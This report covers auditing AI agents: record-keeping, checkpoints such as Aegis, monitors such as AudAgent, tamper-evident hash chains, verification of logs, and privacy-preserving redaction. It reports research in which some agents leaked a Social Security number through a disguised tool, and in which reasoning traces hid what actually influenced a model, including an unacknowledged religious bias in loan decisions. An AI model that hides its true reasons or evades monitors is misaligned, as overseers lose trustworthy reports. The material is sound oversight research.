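| Approval | Employee 27 approved this text at 14:31 | Did the disclosure break the rule? |
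| Parent task | Employee 27's request of 14:20, passed on by the support agent; first attempt blocked at 14:29 | Who started the work, and was this a retry? |

The version number matters because the shop may have changed the rule since the email went out. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system whose records include the version number, the call's input, the result of every rule and a unique number that matches each request to its record.

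The approval entry should preserve the text that the employee saw. Otherwise, if the agent changed the message afterwards, the auditor would not know what the employee had agreed to. A complete entry shows that someone clicked a button, but an auditor should not treat it as evidence that anyone read the message, because people often approve requests without reading them closely.

Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, recommends linking every action to the request that triggered it and storing the agent's reasoning. The link is essential, but the stored reasoning is weaker evidence because a trace can omit conclusions that appear in the answer, as sometimes happened in TOP-Bench. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, likewise distinguish an account that merely rationalises an outcome from a testable explanation. For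 example, an auditor can test the claim that the hospital detail came from the notes by checking the query and the rows it returned.

Storing full arguments and results takes up space. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which describes a prototype that records and checks agents' actions, estimates that keeping everything a model read could make the record ten to a hundred times larger than the list of events alone. Such a record is also a second copy of the customer's personal data.

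Several parties share the work of producing the record. The agent's developer has to build the logging, because a company that buys the agent usually cannot add a missing approval field through its settings. The developer should also give users a readable list of what the agent did for them. The company that deploys the agent has to decide which actions matter in its business, protect the log and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep their records consistent.

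### Do today's agents keep such records?

Companies can already buy tools, such as Langfuse, Helicone and Arize, that trace what their agents do. These help engineers find faults, but Nian and colleagues argue that a trace of prompts and tool names can lack the approvals, data categories and callers that an auditor needs. They also cite a 2024 survey of 17 such tools, in which Dong, Lu and Zhu warned that the tools may have missed links between steps. Some of the tools have probably improved since.

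Nian and colleagues looked for evidence about agents themselves in a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They present the scan as indirect evidence, reasoning that projects that fail basic security checks are unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit.

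That reasoning is only partly convincing. A tool that runs any command the model writes is insecure, but an auditor could still reconstruct what it did from a log of every command. A secure tool might keep no log. The scan shows that these projects had security problems, but not how many of their actions an auditor could reconstruct.

The number of findings also depends on the scanner. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report that their scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws in a test set they built themselves, with six false alarms. Real projects seem to be harder. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings. Automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that none of the scanner's findings in another project,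 Langflow, proved to be a real vulnerability. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, so the total may considerably overstate the number of real flaws.

### A checkpoint before each action

The most reliable time to create a record is just before an action, when the software has the complete tool call and can still stop it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that pauses the agent at each tool call to do this. It extracts all the text from the call, including text in nested data, and checks it for 22 patterns that suggest an attack or a leak. It then applies the company's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It saves each call and the decision about it in a signed record.

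Delay is a weak reason not to keep records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Users would not notice this, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local installation, and a checkpoint on a distant server would take longer. Other prototypes were faster. *Proof of Execution* measured about 2.7 milliseconds per run, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) measured about 0.17 milliseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call.

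The evidence that Aegis stops harmful actions is weaker. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but it works by recognising known patterns, and Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from known techniques. Only two of the 48 involved sending data out. The email to the depot contains no malicious code or suspicious web address, so a pattern scanner would probably let it through unless the shop had written its own rule about customer notes.

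Aegis also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries that contained an "or" condition. At that rate, an agent that makes 300 similar calls in one run would trigger three or four false alarms. If a person had to resolve each one, the checkpoint would bring back some of the approval fatigue it was meant to avoid. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting particular tools from the pattern that caused the errors.

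A checkpoint can record only the calls that pass through it. If a call reaches a tool by another route, Aegis does not record it, and its log would not show that anything was missing. *Mandato* (2026) proposes finding such gaps by counting the calls that arrive at the receiving system and calculating what share of them have a matching record. The shop could do this by comparing its agent log with its mail server's log. *Mandato* sets a target of 100%, even when parts of the system crash and restart, but the test is only planned and has no results yet.

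Even for the calls it logs, Aegis records the agent that made the call and the session it belonged to, but not everyone further up the chain of responsibility, as Nian and colleagues note. In the shop's case, it would identify the mail agent but might not show that the support agent had written the draft.

### Comparing an agent's behaviour with a privacy policy

Aegis checks calls mainly for signs of attack. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) introduces a tool that instead compares an agent's use of personal data with the privacy policy that is supposed to govern it. Such policies are long and vague, so the tool first turns them into a form that software can check. Four language models each read the policy and list the types of data it covers, how the company collects them, what it uses them for, who receives them and how long it keeps them. AudAgent accepts a data type if at least three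 of the models list it.

Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time, agreement among three of four raises confidence to over 94%. This assumes the models make mistakes independently. Models trained on similar text may well misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, so the true figure is probably lower.

While the agent runs, AudAgent monitors the traffic between the user's computer, the model and outside tools. It checks this traffic for personal data, compares each use with the policy and shows violations on screen, or blocks them if the user chooses. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. The provider's policy allowed this, but the user had added a rule against giving the friend's email address to outside tools. AudAgent flagged a violation when the agent put the address into a web search.

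Another test showed why the provider's policy alone may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues asked agents running on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek to handle a US Social Security number, which none of the four providers' policies explicitly protected. All four agents refused to enter the number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one that saved files, only the GPT-4o agent still refused. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents entered the number. AudAgent blocked the disclosure with a built-in rule that did not rely on the model to detect the danger, though the disguise may work less well on newer models.

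AudAgent's main weakness is detecting personal data. It found 75% of the items in one set of 100 samples and 52% in another. Its F1 scores, which also account for false alarms, were 0.80 and 0.57 out of a possible 1. Anything it misses never reaches the policy check, so a clean report is weak evidence that an agent complied.

AudAgent might well miss the hospital detail, because a sentence about someone's whereabouts has no fixed format, unlike a Social Security number. Even if AudAgent found the detail, it could pass it as relevant, because it classifies each use only as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the hospital stay explains the new delivery date. The depot needed only the date, so the shop would need a specific rule about customer notes, as it would with Aegis.

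### What can an auditor recover when the log is missing?

Agents' work often gets separated from its records, for example when someone copies text into a report or a ticketing system. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to identify which agent wrote each part of such text when it was written by several agents. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely the agent is to choose particular words. Readers do not notice the difference, but an auditor who holds all the keys can calculate which one best fits each passage.

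With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. Language models given only the text attributed 19% to 32% correctly, little better than guessing. The signals did not significantly affect the agents' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

Knowing who wrote a passage does not establish who caused a failure. The researchers also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and tested whether automated methods could identify the agent responsible. The methods were correct in at most 4.2% of cases without the signals and in 21.5% to 24.5% with them. Even with the signals, an auditor who relied on these methods would blame the wrong agent about three times out of four.

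Even when the transcripts were complete and included every name, the same automated methods identified the responsible agent in only 35% to 54% of cases and the decisive step in 13% to 26%. The cases were failed tasks rather than privacy breaches, but the results suggest that a person still has to read even a good log carefully.

In the shop's case, the method could show which agent wrote the sentence about the hospital. It could not recover the database query, the rule or the employee's approval, because none of these left a trace in the email. The method works only if every agent had a key from the start, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The researchers did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the signal.

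*Auditable Agents* acknowledges that the scanner, Aegis and this recovery method come from overlapping teams that include some of the people who wrote it. Nobody has yet combined the three to audit a single working system from beginning to end. The evidence supports the claim that good records are technically feasible, but not that they lead to correct verdicts in practice.

### Why records break between organisations

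Suppose an outside vendor runs the mail agent. The shop's log contains the employee's request and the customer record. The vendor's log contains the blocked attempt and the final email, and the courier has only the message it received. Even if each log is complete, nobody can answer the depot's complaint from one log alone.

An auditor can join the logs only if they have something in common, such as a task number that the shop's agent passes to the vendor's. If the vendor discards the number, its log leads back only as far as the mail agent, with no link to the shop's employee. The two companies may also record events differently. One might log an approval as a separate event, and the other as a change in a message's status.

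Pooling the logs would solve this, but the vendor would see the shop's customer data and the shop might see records about the vendor's other clients. Nian and colleagues list the unsolved problem of how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record. The hidden signals in the text could help because they reveal authorship without anyone sharing a log, but every company involved would have to adopt them in advance.

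Delegation also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The vendor's agent sent the email, the shop's agent supplied the hospital detail, and the shop's employee approved the text. A joined record can establish that sequence, but how much each party should answer for the outcome depends on their contracts and the law.

### Records that nobody acts on

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but its security team did not document the incident for up to 55 days, and the records protected no one during that time.

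Nian and colleagues define detection delay as the time between a violation and the point when the record is sufficient to reveal it. By that definition, the delay in the Medicare case could have been close to zero, so the measure would not reflect this kind of failure. A company that wants to know whether its audit trail works should also measure how long people take to notice a violation and act on it.

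Automatic flags shorten that time only if someone responds to them. In a test of *ATI*, the log flagged a request that read private data from two offices, a pattern that can indicate compositional leakage. The flag did not stop the request, so protection depended on whoever received the flag. On approvals, *Mandato* similarly warns that "oversight that operators bypass is oversight in name only", and plans to measure how often people abandon the review screen.

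To act on its records, the shop could give a named person the authority to suspend the mail agent and have that person regularly read a sample of the messages that employees approved. The customer in hospital cannot do this, because the log belongs to the shop. The shop learned of the disclosure only because somebody at the depot reported it.

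## How can an outsider tell that the record is true and complete?

The online shop keeps the log of its own agents, so a customer or courier who disputes what happened has to rely on a record that the shop wrote and could have changed. Cryptography can reveal later changes, but it cannot show that the entries were accurate when the software wrote them or that none are missing.

### Four levels of protection

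Nian and colleagues use four levels to grade how well a log is protected. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection.

| Level | How it works | What an outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | Anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a trace | Everyone with write access |
| Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Whoever administers the storage |
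| Hash-chained | Each entry carries a value computed from the entry before it | That nobody has recomputed the whole chain |
| Signed | The log's keeper signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature | Whoever holds the private key |

Aegis, which both chains and signs its records, reaches the highest level. But a company that holds its own signing key can rewrite its log and sign the new version, so a signature protects the log better against intruders than against the company.

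### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the data gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

In a hash chain, the software computes each value from the previous value and the new entry. As a simple stand-in for a real hash function, it could multiply the previous value by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. Suppose the shop's support agent logs how many customer records it opened for each of three tasks.

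| Entry | Records opened | Calculation | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 480 | 7 × 12 + 480 = 564 | 564 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 × 564 + 7 = 3,955 | 955 |

Somebody later changes 480 to 48 to hide an excessive search. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 12 + 48 = 132 for entry 2, which does not match the stored 564. If the forger also changes the stored value to 132, entry 3 fails, because 7 × 132 + 7 gives 931 instead of 955. (The arithmetic is much easier to fool than a real hash function. An entry of 1,480 would also give 564.)

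A forger who controls the whole log can recompute every value. The entries 12, 48 and 7 with the values 012, 132 and 931 form a valid chain, and only someone who already had the original final value, 955, could tell that the chain had been changed. The shop therefore needs to give its latest value to an outside party at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. Each anchored value makes it possible to detect changes to any entry up to that point, but the shop could still rewrite anything it logged afterwards.

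### Finding one entry among a million

To check an early entry in a chain of a million against the latest value, an auditor would have to recompute almost a million hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single value, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of values, so a million entries take 20 rounds (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

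To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log's keeper supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash from each round of pairing. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, and hashes again. After repeating this with each of the 20 neighbouring hashes, the auditor should arrive at the root. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes. The shop could use such a proof to show the depot the entry about one email without revealing any other customer's data.

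### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these techniques in a prototype. It intercepts each tool call, records it in a fixed format and adds it to a hash chain. It then gathers every 100 events into a Merkle tree with root M and hashes that root together with the previous group's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ∥ joins two values. The prototype publishes only the 32-byte R on a public blockchain. If someone removes a whole group of events, the next group no longer links to anything. The events' contents are stored separately and encrypted with a different key for each event, so a company can disclose three events out of a thousand without exposing the others.

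The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often the prototype detected each kind of change.

| Change to the log | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different but consistent version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

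The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry depends on it. The last row matters most to an outsider, because a company that rewrote its own log would make the new version consistent. The scores are largely what the mathematics predicts, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a group. Most of the events were synthetic, but 38 from a real coding agent showed a similar pattern. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, groups of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of activity unprotected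 at any time.

### A blockchain or an independent witness?

The outside party could also be an auditor, a timestamping service or a transparency log, a public append-only log with roots countersigned by independent witnesses. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the advantage of a public blockchain is that the parties to a dispute need not have agreed beforehand whom to trust. If they have agreed, a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. The researchers did not compare their system with these alternatives.

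The shop and the courier already do business together and could name a witness in their contract, so they would gain little from a blockchain. It would be more useful for agents from two companies that have never dealt with each other. A witness can also complain when an expected hash doesn't arrive, whereas with a blockchain someone has to be watching to notice. Neither preserves the log itself, so if the shop loses or withholds the contents, the hash proves only that a log existed.

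### Unchanged, true and complete

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead, because an outsider needs to establish three different things about it.

| Claim about the log | How it could fail at the shop | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed it | An employee deletes the blocked attempt after the complaint | A hash chain with outside anchoring |
| It was true when written | The agent's software logs an approval that nobody gave | A record kept by a separate approval system |
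| It is complete | The agent sends another email that never reaches the log | Matching the log against the mail server's records |

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that an unaltered log can still be false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

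Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no such seal can show that a log is complete. The shop's agent might send two approved emails and log them, or it might do the same and also send an unapproved email that never reaches the log. The log is identical in both cases, and so are its hashes, signatures and anchored values, because the software computes all of these from the entries. Checking the log alone therefore cannot confirm that a person approved every email the agent sent.

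Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, or included an argument SWE-agent did not accept, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, in each case for one of these two reasons. SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, but an auditor investigating whether an agent had tried something forbidden would want to know about them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that programs writing to a log at the same time can also overwrite each other's entries. In its measurements, 9.66% of records disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all entries through a single writer.

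Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models and 20 people to judge whether the records were intact. The model that best distinguished altered from unaltered records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the unaltered ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. The people, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

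### What a second record adds

Infrastructure outside the agent can keep a separate record to check the agent's log against. Dai and colleagues used a ledger to record all traffic between the agent's software and the model, as well as every process the software started and every file it changed. They then compared the ledger and the agent's log in both directions. Events found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log had been invented or altered. The comparison caught all 28 false records that had passed the hash-chain check.

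In a stricter test, rules fixed before the runs began caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, rules chosen in advance wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, so a company would need to adapt the rules to its own software. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

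Where the second record is made matters. In one experiment, the software reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result. The record of processes contradicted that result in all 11 cases. The company that runs the agent could also falsify the ledger, but the model's provider may have its own copy. Dai and colleagues found that the provider's copies matched the ledger exactly for 708 model calls.

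An outsider can also compare the agent's log with the logs of the service that received its actions. In an invented case from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway logged four from the same account. The mismatch doesn't show whether the agent sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the agent's log lost an entry, or a person used the account. A matching count is convincing only if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway. An auditor checking which customer records an agent read would need the database's logs instead.

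An outsider can also use a separate record to check whether an approval was real. In Zhao's case, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of an approval for it. If the server's records are complete, this one email disproves the claim that a person approved every email with an attachment.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for each call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. If an outside vendor ran the shop's mail agent, the shop could use the courier's receipts to check the vendor's account of what the agent sent. The log timestamps each receipt itself, so the courier could not backdate one. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, but no service had adopted the scheme as of May 2026. An agent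 that contacts a service outside the scheme leaves no receipt. A Merkle proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every relevant receipt. Publishing receipts in several independent logs would make a receipt harder to hide.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts issued by the software that runs the agent. These receipts can reveal that a model invented or omitted a tool call in its report, but an outsider still has to trust the company running that software.

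Sequence numbers help in a more limited way. If entry 5 follows entry 3, an auditor knows that entry 4 is missing, but an action that the software never logged leaves no gap. The numbers would be more useful if a separate system issued one before each action and the receiving service rejected any call without one. An issued number with no log entry would then point to either an abandoned action or a missing record.

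### Is a reasoning trace evidence of why data was used?

Even with a true and complete record of the email to the depot, an auditor might want to know why the agent included the hospital detail. The auditor could read the model's reasoning trace, but it may leave out things that influenced the model. The guide *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers to test whether traces represent a model's decision process before treating them as evidence of it.

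The auditor may not be able to get the full trace either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries, and Google's programming interface returns a signed code instead of the text. Agent Flight Recorder leaves traces out, partly because they raise privacy concerns and model providers may forbid customers to log them.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested how often a model's reasoning trace reveals an influence on its result. They gave seven models a task with and without an irrelevant detail, such as a passing remark that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. When the detail changed the result, another model read the trace and judged whether the detail had played a part. They told the judging model which detail to look for, which an auditor often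 would not know.

| Task | Influence detected in the trace |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% of changed choices |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% of conditions that shifted ratings (46% for hiring, 42% for medical cases) |
| Answering questions after examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern | 5% of changed answers in six models, 75% in the seventh |
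| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 93% of changed choices |

Traces were more informative when the model had to reason in several steps to connect the detail with its choice. Detection rose from 12% to 51% on the everyday choices that the researchers could adapt to require such reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15 steps before they depended on written reasoning, while most of the other models needed only six. More capable models may therefore leave less of their reasoning in the trace. The researchers had only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, which may have omitted some influences.

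Other models acknowledge influences more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's hints pointed to a particular answer, which may have given the models more reason to discuss them than a passing remark would.

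A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) investigates this gap further. The search probably overcounts admissions of influence in the traces, since a trace can contain a mention of a hint without any admission that it mattered. Still, an agent's explanation to its user is likely to be weaker evidence than its trace.

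A detail's absence from a trace is stronger evidence that it had no influence when such traces usually reveal influences. Suppose an auditor thinks the hospital stay is as likely to have affected one of the agent's decisions as not, and the trace does not mention it. If traces reveal 16% of influences and never include false ones, the probability that it had an effect falls only from 50% to 46% (0.84 ÷ 1.84). If they reveal 93%, the rate found for coding, it falls to about 7% (0.07 ÷ 1.07). An auditor rarely knows which rate applies to the agent.

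A trace that mentions a hospital stay shows that the model had that information, but does not prove that the information changed the decision. An auditor can therefore use a trace as a lead, but should base any finding on what the agent read, sent and did.

Repeating a decision with one fact changed gives better evidence of whether that fact influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues did this with 2,500 loan applications, changing only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

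The shop's auditor could run the agent many times with and without the hospital note. The auditor would need access to the same model version, and the comparison would measure the note's average effect, which might not explain what happened in the disputed case.

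## How can agents be audited without putting their users under surveillance?

A record that lets an auditor reconstruct an agent's run also reveals details of the life of the person the agent works for. For the office assistant's Lisbon task, a full record would contain the clinic appointment, the pharmacy payment and the names of other people in the calendar that week. Those people may never have used the assistant and may not know the record exists.

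*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses logs of what agents receive and do, and warns that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents might be "tantamount to information about the users". Agents may also be easier to monitor than people because their activity passes through the company that runs them, and a company or government could abuse that access. The paper therefore proposes collecting detail in proportion to the risk of the agent's work. It also points out that software can check an agent's actions as they happen without storing a log.

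Later guidance differs on how much data to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against retaining everything, because developers and auditors could see workers' actions, credentials and private records they do not need. It calls for retention rules, role-based access, and a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

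### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

Once a company has stored records, a court can order it to keep them or hand them over for purposes unrelated to auditing. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and many API customers. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their data.

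OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI would still keep the data it had preserved before that date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. In October, OpenAI described the remaining data as limited and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

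The court separately ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, these dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted and temporary chats, so they were not the ones OpenAI had kept under the first order. A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on: a smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

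Deleting records carries a legal risk too. In July 2026, the news outlets asked the court to penalise OpenAI, and one of their lawyers accused it of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A company that deletes agents' traces on a schedule it set before any dispute can at least explain why they are gone.

The ChatGPT logs contained conversations, but an agent's trace can also contain the mail, calendar entries and bank records the agent opened. A similar order for agent traces could therefore expose much more about users and the people they deal with.

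### Removing identities but keeping the evidence

Redacting names from a trace can make it less useful without making it anonymous. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on invented workflows with planted faults. In one, the software should have delivered 64 records belonging to customer A but delivered 16 of customer B's. To repair the fault, an engineer needs to know that the records belong to the wrong customer, but not who either customer is.

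The researchers prepared several versions of each trace. Using each version, a diagnostic program tried to repair the fault and a matching program tried to pick the requested customer from a list of 32.

| Version of the trace | Correct output after diagnosis (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer uniquely identified (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 210 | 65 |
| Recognisable identifiers replaced with placeholders | 140 | 225 |
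| Sensitive fields removed | 140 | 221 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 |
| Pseudonyms that change with each run | 210 | 0 |

Both kinds of redaction removed the evidence of a mismatch but left identifiers elsewhere, such as an encoded email address in a notification. The full trace revealed the identity of the customer the request concerned in all 240 runs. It looks safer than the redacted traces only because it often exposed several customers at once, and the matching program could not tell which one the request concerned.

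A comparison fact is the answer to a question about the data, such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". Trusted software works it out from the full trace and shares only the answer. The weakness is that somebody must choose the questions in advance. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written diagnostic program, it produced correct outputs for all 42 faulty runs when given pseudonyms, but for only 39 when given comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the facts omitted a file setting that the program needed.

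The zeros in the table may also be optimistic, because the researchers wrote the pseudonym software for the forms of identity in their own test data. Even with names removed, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever version they received. Only three of the 32 customers had any records, so guessing among those three would succeed in about 80 of the runs. Removing certain counts from the comparison facts stopped this attack without preventing any of the original program's repairs.

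A log can also store a reference instead of content, for example "calendar entry 312, version 2" in place of the clinic appointment. An auditor with permission can look up the entry. But if the employee has deleted it, the auditor will find nothing, and if the calendar keeps only the latest version, the auditor may read something the assistant never saw. Even without appointment details, a reference that names a clinic's booking system reveals a good deal about the employee.

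### Why hashing a phone number does not hide it

Suppose a log stores the hash of a phone number so that an auditor can later check which number an agent used. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, but anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tests a billion a second needs only ten seconds:

10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 seconds

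A commitment prevents this by adding a secret random value *r* to the message *m* before hashing:

C = H(r ∥ m)

The log stores only C. If *r* has 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even someone who suspected a particular phone number would need about 10²² years to try every value of *r* at the same speed. To prove which number the agent used, the log's keeper reveals *r* and *m*, and the auditor recomputes C. If the keeper substituted another number, the recomputed hash would not match the one in the log.

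The software must choose a new *r* each time and keep it outside the log. The same phone number then gives a different C in every run, so an outsider cannot link the runs. But an auditor who sees only the commitments also cannot tell if the agent contacted the same person fifty times. Hashing every number with one secret key would keep repeated contacts visible, but anyone who obtained the key could again test all ten billion numbers in ten seconds.

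### Giving each trace an end date

Deleting the data from an agent's run is difficult when copies are scattered across logs, caches and memory. In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie gives the example of a home assistant that adjusts heating and charges a car when electricity is cheap. Its plans, device logs and weekly notes can add up to a profile of the household's routines.

Navaie proposes tagging every plan, log, cached result and other stored item from a run with the same identifier. A single "delete this run" command would then remove them all and confirm the deletion. A small, separate audit trail would keep only essential facts about each event and would have its own expiry date. Software could also check whether an agent deletes data on time. Zheng and colleagues built a timer into AudAgent that tracks how long an agent keeps personal data, with a limit of 30 days in their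 example.

A run identifier helps only if it stays attached to the data. If an assistant combines facts from two runs into one memory, that memory needs both identifiers, or deleting one run will leave its facts in the memory. Copies held elsewhere are even harder to delete. Smart devices may send usage data to their manufacturers, and the finance department keeps the email it received. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial agents, points out that earlier audits of commercial AI products examined tracking and data sharing but not the privacy risks of memory.

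Many organisations already have trouble deleting ordinary records, as 32 European data protection authorities found in a review of 764 organisations described in Reed Smith's *EDPB report on the right to erasure*. Some used weak anonymisation instead of deletion, and organisations struggled to set retention periods and remove data from backups, according to IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop*. An agent that writes to many systems in a single run is likely to make these problems worse.

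Short retention also destroys evidence of problems that take time to notice. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias might show up only across many decisions, long after the first ones. If OpenAI had deleted all detailed traces after 30 days, the team that later reviewed the Medicare incident might have had only a small audit record.

### Destroying the key instead of the entry

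Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the links that prove the other entries are unchanged. To avoid this, the software can encrypt an entry's contents, store them outside the log and put only a hash of the encrypted text in the chain. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key. Nobody can then read the contents, but auditors can still verify the chain because the hash has not changed.

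In Agent Flight Recorder, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole group of events, and derives the group's key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key is not enough, because anyone with the group's key can recreate it. By the same logic, anyone with the master secret can recreate the group's key. A separate random key for each run would be easier to destroy permanently, but the company would have more keys to manage.

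Agent Flight Recorder's permanent log also contains a hash of each event's unencrypted contents, and the paper doesn't describe adding a secret random value before hashing. Even after the key is destroyed, someone who guessed the full contents could confirm the guess, as with the phone number. A commitment would prevent this, provided the company also destroyed the random value.

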